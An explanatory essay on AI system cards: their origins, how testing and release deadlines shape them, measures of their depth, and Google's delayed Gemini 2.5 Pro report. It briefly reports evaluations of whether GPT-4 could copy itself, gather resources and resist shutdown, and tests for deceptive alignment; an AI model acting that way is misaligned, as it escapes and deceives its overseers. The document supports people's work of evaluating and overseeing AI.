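# How AI developers' system cards differ in depth, and what the pressure to release quickly does to them

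## What a system card is and what it is for

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model it is deploying. It covers what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for, what safeguards surround the model, and why the developer judged the release acceptable. The large developers publish these reports for their frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability, but under different names and with very different amounts of detail. Some cards run to about twenty pages and others to more than three hundred. A few have appeared weeks after the model, and some models have never had one.

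### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Most of the team worked at Google, and they were concerned with narrow classifiers used in policing, hiring and medicine. Commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when it came to light that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper proposed breaking test results down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group.

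The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors affecting performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. From the start, developers could decide how much to disclose. They did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues conceded that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

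A model card describes a model on its own, but what a user can get out of a chatbot also depends on filters, usage rules and account monitoring. Meta made this argument for looking at the whole system when it introduced "system cards" in February 2022, pointing out that the same kind of image classifier behaves differently in a tool that flags harmful posts than in one that recommends posts. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 Meta system cards, most of them explaining to general readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. These cards explained products and were not a source for judging whether a model was safe to release.

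OpenAI adopted the name and used it for that second purpose. It issued a card with the preview of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and a much longer one with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* cites both model cards and system cards as its inspiration, but its subject had moved far from theirs. Its twelve headings range from hallucination (confident false statements) and bias to weapons proliferation, cyberattacks and the chance that the model might copy itself and gather resources.

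Several other documents sit near the system card, and people often mix them up.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's intended uses, test results and limits; Google uses the name for its short launch document | With the model |
| System card | A model as deployed: capabilities, risks, safeguards, reasons for release | At launch, or some time after |
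| Technical report | How the developer built the model, and its scores on capability tests | Usually at launch |
| Safety framework | The developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear | Independent of any launch |
| Risk report | The risk from a developer's models | Periodically, not tied to one launch |

"System card" is also a general term for launch reports of this kind, whatever the developer calls them. In practice, a system card can overlap with other reports. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI had released a 98-page technical report and a 60-page system card, and that the report included the whole card.

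The safety framework matters most for reading a modern card because it sets the standard by which the developer judges its own results. Its central device is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biological risk in OpenAI's framework if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and that nine of those frameworks set such thresholds.

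OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the first of these frameworks to September 2023 and OpenAI's own to that December. So when OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 card, it had no framework to measure the model against, but it could describe risks and what it had done about them. A developer writing a card today can make a more demanding case by stating a threshold, reporting the tests, and arguing that the model falls below it or that the safeguards are good enough.

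A system card's depth is the share of the evidence and reasoning behind its safety claims that an outsider can inspect. Length is a poor guide to depth, because a short card can reasonably rely on an earlier one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), for example, starts from the safeguards of the previous version. Depth also differs from candour, which is whether a card reports findings unfavourable to the developer.

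Early disclosures varied in detail. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), compared several documents that cited the same Mitchell paper. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 4.5 per cent from GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it used "a new mix" of publicly available data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method. NTIA complained that readers could not tell whether missing information had been withheld or was unknown.

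### How a release produces a card

GPT-4 makes a good worked example because OpenAI put dates on many of the steps.

The model finished its initial training in August 2022. Initial training produces a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, and further training produces many more. OpenAI's card concentrates on two of them. One is an early version trained to follow instructions, with few safety measures. The other is the launch version, which was trained further to make it more helpful and less harmful. Testing the early version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, while testing the launch version shows how well the safeguards work.

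Developers also test the model internally during this further training. OpenAI built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare checkpoints quickly. Newer cards add dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The hard part of these evaluations is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. If testers don't try hard enough, the model scores low and can appear safer than it is. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed contain a commitment on elicitation.

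Outside evaluators are people or organisations, independent of the developer, who test the model or review the evidence. OpenAI began recruiting them for GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than fifty experts. Some did red teaming, deliberately attacking the model to find its flaws. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this.

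The finding has important qualifications. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. It also never had the final version, which handled longer inputs and solved some problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote in a document accompanying the launch that ARC would need to test the deployed model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about that model's capabilities of this kind.

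Drafting overlaps with testing, since a team can write up the method and early results while later tests are still running. The team can't report final figures until it has the final model. At sign-off, people with authority over the release decide whether the evidence supports it. If the company has a safety framework, it compares the results with the framework's thresholds at this stage. The company then launches the model.

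OpenAI ran its internal adversarial testing of the launch version of GPT-4 on Friday, 10 March 2023. Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* that the model went public the following Tuesday, in what she called an increasingly heated competition. Four days is very little time to find a serious problem, fix it, test again and rewrite the relevant pages of the system card. However, OpenAI had tested several similar versions in the preceding weeks and had spent six months on safety work before launch. The card does not show that a fixed launch date drove the schedule, but the dates suggest that such a deadline would limit how much OpenAI could do about problems found in final testing.

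Suppose a company has promised customers a launch at the end of the month, and the final checkpoint arrives ten days late. Every step that depends on that checkpoint starts late, but the launch date stays the same. The company can shorten the tests, or rely on results from an earlier checkpoint and assume they carry over. It can give outside evaluators one week instead of the three they expected. It can cut back on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities, which is easy to cut because it has no obvious end point. Or it can launch on time and finish the system card afterwards. If the company discovers a problem after launch, it can still withdraw most models, but it can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded the parameters.

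Readers can tell when a system card is published late, but they have little way of telling that testing was cut short unless the developer reports which checkpoint it tested, when, and for how long. These procedural details are often the most informative part of a card, and a card without them is hard to judge no matter how many scores it contains.

In 2023, OpenAI named "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" among its concerns and gave them as one reason it spent six months on safety work. It also asked forecasters how to reduce the pressure on the wider field. Their suggestions included delaying a further six months, which OpenAI did not do.

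### Who uses a card, and for what

The original purpose was to inform the people who use a model or build on it. A hospital or bank choosing a model needs to know what the developer advises against and where the model fails. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the section on known limitations perhaps the most useful for such buyers, because they can use it to decide where to add a filter or a human check. There is some evidence that this kind of documentation affects choices. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, found a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, though those were mostly short cards for developers. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long model and system cards are important but do not serve ordinary users or the people whom AI systems affect. That seems right, since hardly anyone reads a three-hundred-page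 document before using a chatbot.

Long cards have a different audience of outside researchers, government institutes and journalists who want to check a safety claim. These readers need to know how a test was run more than they need its conclusion. They can learn little from the finding that a model was "ineffective at replicating itself" until they know that ARC tested it without fine-tuning and without access to the final version. Then they can decide how much weight to give the finding. A card still allows only a partial check, because the developer chose which tests to report, and outsiders without access to the model cannot rerun most of them.

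A card also gives people a way to hold a company to its promises. If a safety framework commits a developer to certain tests before deployment, people outside the company can look for those tests in the card. Regulators and critics rely on this, as do employees who want to know whether their employer has kept its word. It works best when the framework is specific, because a promise to test "as appropriate" leaves little to compare with the card.

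Other developers and evaluators read system cards to learn evaluation methods. The GPT-4 card described ARC's set-up for testing self-replication in enough detail to imitate, which gave other laboratories a starting point. Competitors and the public get most of this benefit, so a company weighing only its own interest will tend to publish too little about its methods.

Finally, the developer's own managers rely on the system card. Having to write down why a release is acceptable may expose a weak argument before the release. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections of the model card as a way to encourage more responsible practice during development, and NTIA likewise hoped that documentation would prompt developers to reflect. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders rarely learn about a launch that someone postponed after reading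 a draft.

A card published a month after launch is still useful to researchers and other laboratories, but it comes too late for customers who adopted the model in the first week. Writing it may also have made the company judge the release more carefully, but that depends on whether a full draft existed when the company decided to release the model, which the public cannot see.

### What detailed reporting costs

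The most direct burden of producing a system card is staff time. GPT-4's card drew on the work of more than fifty outside experts, as well as contracted cybersecurity testers, recruited forecasters and an internal evaluation team. The people who understand the tests well enough to write them up are usually the ones who run them, so in the last weeks before a launch, writing takes time away from testing. This delays the release, and a delay loses sales in a market where rivals release models every few months.

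Commercial secrecy is a better reason for a thin technical report than for a thin safety section. A rival could learn a good deal from a model's architecture, data mix or training method, but much less from the finding that the model gave poor advice on culturing a pathogen, or from the number of days an evaluator had to test it.

A full account of how testers extracted dangerous advice from a model would also show attackers how to do it. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI partly avoided this by using a leukaemia drug in place of a dangerous compound. Starting from the drug, the tester showed that the model, connected to chemistry tools, could find a similar compound that could be purchased. OpenAI noted that the same steps could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Developers can also describe a test in general terms and give the details to a government body. However, outsiders cannot check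 a developer's claim that the details are too dangerous to publish.

Legal exposure pushes companies towards vagueness, because a regulator or a plaintiff can later show that a precise statement about testing was false. That risk has grown as California and the European Union have turned parts of this reporting into law. Candour can also bring bad press. The DALL·E 2 card acknowledged that the system could reinforce stereotypes, and Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* quoted that admission against OpenAI. A company that had investigated less or written less down would have given the reporter less to use.

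### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers accepted voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text. In the sixth commitment, companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies should include results on dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

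The commitments set no deadline, so it is unclear whether a report may come out a week or two months after a release. This matters for judging whether Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the promise. The phrase "within scope" is also ambiguous. The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they give examples of that frontier including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model since then. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, they don't require a report from a company that merely catches up with its rivals.

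A second group of companies signed in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same reporting clause but applies it to new models more powerful than the company's own previous best. This closes the loophole for companies behind the leaders, though it still exempts a smaller or cheaper model that millions of people might use. Both versions were to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

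The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the UK government announced sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the signatories affirmed the earlier practice of publicly reporting "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to say how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. The definition of frontier AI covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company whose model only matches them is no longer out of scope.

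In paragraph VII, companies make a new promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, except where publication would increase risk, or where it would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Both exceptions guard against real harms, but no one is appointed to decide when they apply, so each company decides for itself when its commercial interest outweighs the public's.

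## How the depth of a system card can be measured

Each company decides how much to disclose, so outsiders have looked for ways to measure the differences. The easiest is to count pages. In July 2026 Andy Jones counted 319 pages in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 160 in Meta's report on Muse Spark, 77 in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and 26 in Google's safety report on Gemini 3. The longest is about twelve times as long as the shortest.

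A word count, unlike a page count, isn't inflated by pages filled with charts. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents for 28 models from nine developers into a set of trading cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives the document's length as 28,000 words, which would fill about seventy pages of plain text.

Neither count is a good measure of depth. Google splits its reporting between a short model card and a separate safety report, so a count of either document leaves out part of what it published, and a company that puts the same material in one file looks more open. A card can also be long because it includes material with little bearing on the release decision, such as scores on mathematics tests. And a developer may describe one biology test over three pages and the next in two lines, a difference that doesn't show up in an overall count.

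### From a test result to evidence

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a practice computer network by itself, and the card reports only that the model failed. The reader can't tell whether it failed once or a thousand times. If the card reports 0 successes in 10 attempts, the reader can calculate how high the model's true success rate might be. If the model's chance of success on any one attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.26. So a model that breaks in about a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in roughly one test out of twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten failures only rule out success rates above about 26 per cent.

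With 0 successes in 100 attempts, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent. When the number of attempts is large, dividing three by that number gives a good approximation. To get the bound below 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 attempts without a success. Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on the danger and on how easily an attacker can try again. An attacker who made twenty attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, would have about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

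The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard. If the same broken tool caused all ten failures, they amount to one piece of evidence. The reader therefore needs to know about elicitation, including whether the model had working tools and enough time, and whether anyone improved its instructions after the first failures. The reader also needs to know whether the safeguards were on, because a refusal can count as a failure without revealing anything about ability.

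A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, can also change what the result means. If professional security testers break into this network one time in ten, an equally skilled model would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. Ten failures would be poor evidence that the model is below professional level.

The developer should also state how many successes would have counted as a warning, and whether it set that number before running the test. Finally, it should name the checkpoint it tested.

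Details like these have changed how published results look. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro documented their chemical and biological tests. Google had compared Gemini's scores only with those of other Gemini models, which showed little more than that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favours Gemini on one test, where the experts had answered a harder version, but it still makes the results look much more serious.

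In OpenAI's report on o3, the result of one test depended on its format. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI named the format it had used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report. But a reader without specialist knowledge would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

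### Checklists for individual reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model performed, what baseline they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. Developers can use the criteria when writing a card, and outsiders can use them to judge the finished card.

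Under STREAM, developers should report nearly everything missing from the network example, including the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. They should also state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Honest answers on those last two points would greatly help an outsider judge whether the launch date had left too little time for analysis.

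None of the three reports came close to meeting the whole standard. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by another model), and Reed and colleagues counted 23 in their overall comparison. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19.

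The companies left out different things. Google was the only one to give confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports and found that 16 criteria were at least partly met, 8 of them fully. So each company could improve its cards a good deal by copying its rivals. The other seven criteria would take more work, because none of the three reports met them. They included an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

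Omitting an example question is a bigger problem when the test is private. Anthropic reported results on 33 biological weapons questions that outsiders cannot see. Readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, so they could not judge what a high score implied. A single example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have helped without spoiling the rest of the test.

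Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. Two of the three analysts graded most of the tests independently, and they invited the companies to dispute the results, though they acknowledge that some of the grading came down to judgement. All three reports predate STREAM, so the figures can't be taken as grades for the cards of 2026. STREAM is also narrow, since its first version leaves out red teaming and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people to do something harmful.

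While STREAM concentrates on the test, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances around it: who did the testing, what access the testers had, who paid them and whether anyone reviewed their work. It scores 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It gives each report a mark on nine components, with 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

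The 20 reports averaged 0.86. They did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on explaining what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which includes how a developer selected and paid the evaluators. Only 7 reports specified what resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model, computing power or time. None stated the conditions under which its findings would go out of date, for instance after substantial further training. The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 would have needed such a condition because it did not cover the final model.

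Quality also varied within a single company. Four Google documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. The 1.44, for the technical paper on Gemini 1.5, was the highest score in the survey. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model and a 2023 report from Mistral shared the lowest score, 0.22. Staufer and colleagues also searched 21 laws, standards and company policies for guidance on reporting. Only two included a request for information about evaluators' access and resources, and neither was a company policy.

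Both of these surveys required people to do a lot of reading. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work with a tool that draws on existing public databases and covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. For the median benchmark, the documentation filled 10.7 per cent of the fields in the tool's template.

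These figures cover far more than frontier models, and a field may be empty because a database missed something the developer published. The evidence on conflicting scores is more useful for reading a system card. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported results, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in about half the groups. So there is a fair chance that another tester would have got a noticeably different score from the one in the card.

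Reporting can also get deeper on one subject and shallower on another. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with model releases and 183 later sources. They found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Concern about bias led to the first model cards. Academics and non-profits now cover bias more thoroughly than developers do, but they cannot provide facts that only the developer has, such as where the training data came from. Interviews with developers suggested that these disclosures get low priority unless they help with product adoption or satisfy a regulator. A company could therefore publish a much longer card than three years ago and still report less about how its model treats different groups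 of people.

### Scores for whole companies

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build products.) A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators, or specific items of information, that it adequately discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time, and the companies could then respond.

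The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The 2025 average isn't comparable with the earlier ones, so the drop doesn't by itself show that developers became less open.

The main reason is that the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same in 2025; 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 from older ones. Many became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

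The group of companies also changed in 2025, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for a sizeable part of the fall in the average score.

Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 every company in the Index submitted its own report, and many used it to publish information for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, puts the share of companies that agreed to take part at 74 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. The Index team had to compile reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public material. That probably lowered their scores, since they volunteered no extra facts, although declining to take part is also a choice about openness.

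Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29. The new questions seem unlikely to explain such large drops, since Amazon lost only 2 points and Google 6 on the same ones.

Safety testing makes up a small part of the Index, which is a drawback for anyone mainly interested in system cards. Only 15 of the 100 indicators fall under its headings for risks and the measures that reduce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for resources, so none of them could have finished above 69 even with perfect marks for everything else. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that the company is open about how it builds and distributes its Granite models, but not that it tests for help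 with biological weapons more thoroughly than Anthropic does.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), from the same month, reached a very different verdict on xAI. It scored the company at around 80 per cent, level with Anthropic and Microsoft, while most other providers fell below 60 per cent.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents that included a model card for Grok 4.1 from November, which covered refusals, dangerous uses and resistance to attack. The two studies also weighted subjects differently. In the Atlas, safety evaluation and critical risks together carry 45 per cent of the marks, against 20 per cent for training data, hardware, software and energy use. A company that writes about safety tests but discloses little about its data will therefore score better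 in the Atlas than in the Index.

The Atlas's criteria were also easier to meet than the Index's. For each topic, an automated search collected passages from public sources, and three language models labelled the coverage "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", with the majority deciding. A company could earn full marks for a substantive account of how its model responds to attempts to get around its safeguards. To earn the Index's points for reproducible tests, it also had to publish the code and prompts.

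Using language models as judges may also have raised the scores. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information about six of the companies, it found a good deal that the human team had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and weeding those out often took deep expertise. Mamirov and colleagues ran their process without people, and it cost less than three dollars to score 50 models. Anyone could therefore repeat it every week, an advantage over an index that took a year to produce. Still, the 80 per cent is best treated as a sign that xAI's newer documents touch on most of the expected safety topics. The score of 14 is better evidence of how little xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 as a whole.

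The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Two of the areas are relevant to system cards.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
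| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Eight of the nine companies got a better grade for information sharing than for risk assessment, and Meta got the same grade for both. The information sharing grade has little to do with the depth of a system card, so this gap doesn't show that companies disclose more than they test. Five of the grade's ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice, answering the Institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could therefore lose marks for not signing a statement, however good its system card was. Other indicators cover lobbying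 and whether a company publishes the standing instructions that it gives its models.

The risk assessment grades are more relevant to system card depth. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly a company describes its elicitation, whether it runs trials with human participants, and whether independent experts test the model before release. No company scored above C+. OpenAI scored slightly higher than the others because it had a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. The Institute wrote that xAI's evaluations "have gaping holes", with no data on whether its models can carry out AI research, and that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions.

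These grades depend heavily on the judges. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot work out why one company got a C+ and another a D+. The Institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices.

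### What a good score can hide

The instruments detect different failures, and a reader who wants to judge a particular card will usually need more than one of them.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Page or word count | A report that is very thin or missing | Whether the pages contain evidence |
| Transparency Index | Silence about data, computing power and use | Whether the safety tests were any good |
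| Transparency Atlas | Safety topics absent from public documents | Whether a detailed passage describes a sound test |
| STREAM | Missing details of a chemical or biological benchmark | Gaps in cyber tests, red teaming or human trials |
| Audit Cards | Missing facts about evaluators, their access and their pay | Whether the evaluators did good work |
| Evaluation Cards | Missing test settings and conflicting published scores | Errors in a result that only one party has reported |
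| Future of Life Institute index | Weak practice across a company, in the view of experts | Whether the company's own claims are true |

Most of these measures record whether information is present, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of quality. Staufer and colleagues state that they graded only the thoroughness of reporting. Under their rules, a report gets full marks for review if it openly states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. That is a reasonable way to grade reporting, but a regulator or customer who saw only the total could mistake it for approval of the tests.

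Companies may also write to raise their scores. Mamirov and colleagues warn that developers could concentrate on the heavily weighted sections of the Atlas and neglect the rest. They expect this problem to be limited because their system gives less credit for superficial statements and because comparisons with other companies and earlier versions should expose selective disclosure. The comparisons may help, but the check for superficial statements is weaker protection, because a language model can recognise a detailed description of a test without determining whether the test was too easy.

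A developer that ran an easy biology test with little effort at elicitation would satisfy most of STREAM's criteria if it documented every step, while one that ran a demanding test and summarised it in two lines would satisfy hardly any. The first developer's report would still be more useful to an expert, who could see that the test was weak and discount the result. The second developer may have done better work, but readers would have to take its word for that. A checklist applied to the published tests also wouldn't reveal whether either developer had left a test out of the card because it disliked the result.

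## Google: a late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a short report for Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, promoting it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card for three weeks. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that model cards and further safety information were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still hadn't published them a week later.

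### The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported criticism that the card left out key safety results, such as how the model responded when red teamers tried to get bioweapon instructions from it. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests when it released the model or had finished them and was withholding the results until all its users had access.

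Google's account supports the second explanation, because the spokesperson said the company had carried out its internal evaluations before the release. If so, Google could have published a summary of the results on 25 March. But the spokesperson gave no results and didn't identify the checkpoint, so outsiders couldn't rule out Bankston's first explanation.

The first card also didn't mention testing by outsiders. Google later added a reference to "third-party external testers" without naming them. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, but didn't answer when Fortune asked whether AISI had examined this one. Google eventually told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release. Any AISI findings therefore came too late to affect the decision to open the model to the public.

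Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave a fuller account in the second half of June, when people had been using the model for nearly three months. Google had tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate machine-learning research. It had also tested for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Some capabilities had risen significantly, but Google concluded that none had reached a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail on chemical and biological tests as "moderate", compared with "high" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

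In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google didn't say when the checks took place, so its reply is consistent with what it told Time.

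The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates of the tests. The first request challenged the definition of deployment that was central to Google's defence.

### Whether a preview counts as a release

Google called the early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and then "preview". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, states that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. By this reasoning, the full report was not late, because Google had not yet made the model generally available.

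Waiting to publish a full report has some advantages. A developer may change a model between the preview and the final version, so a long report on the preview could soon be out of date. A preview can also reveal faults that internal testers missed. However, Google states in its cards that it may update them as a model changes, so it already had a way to publish early results and correct them later.

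The White House commitments give the argument little support, because they cover public releases and make no exception for previews. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have been publicly released, since the public could use it through Google's AI Studio and Google said it was making the model widely available to American college students. It is also easier to tell whether the commitments cover this model than it is for many others, because Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

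Google's better defence is that the White House and Seoul texts set no deadline. A similar code that Google accepted through the G7 in October 2023 also calls for public reporting in general terms. Google could therefore say that it kept its word in June. But on the same reading, a company could publish a year late and still comply. The White House text also calls for adversarial test results, which a developer would normally have before deploying a model, and Google's April card left them out.

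Google's clearest breach of its Seoul commitments was on outside testing. It had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. It could have kept that promise in April by stating that AISI had not tested the model before release. Calling the model a preview did not excuse the omission.

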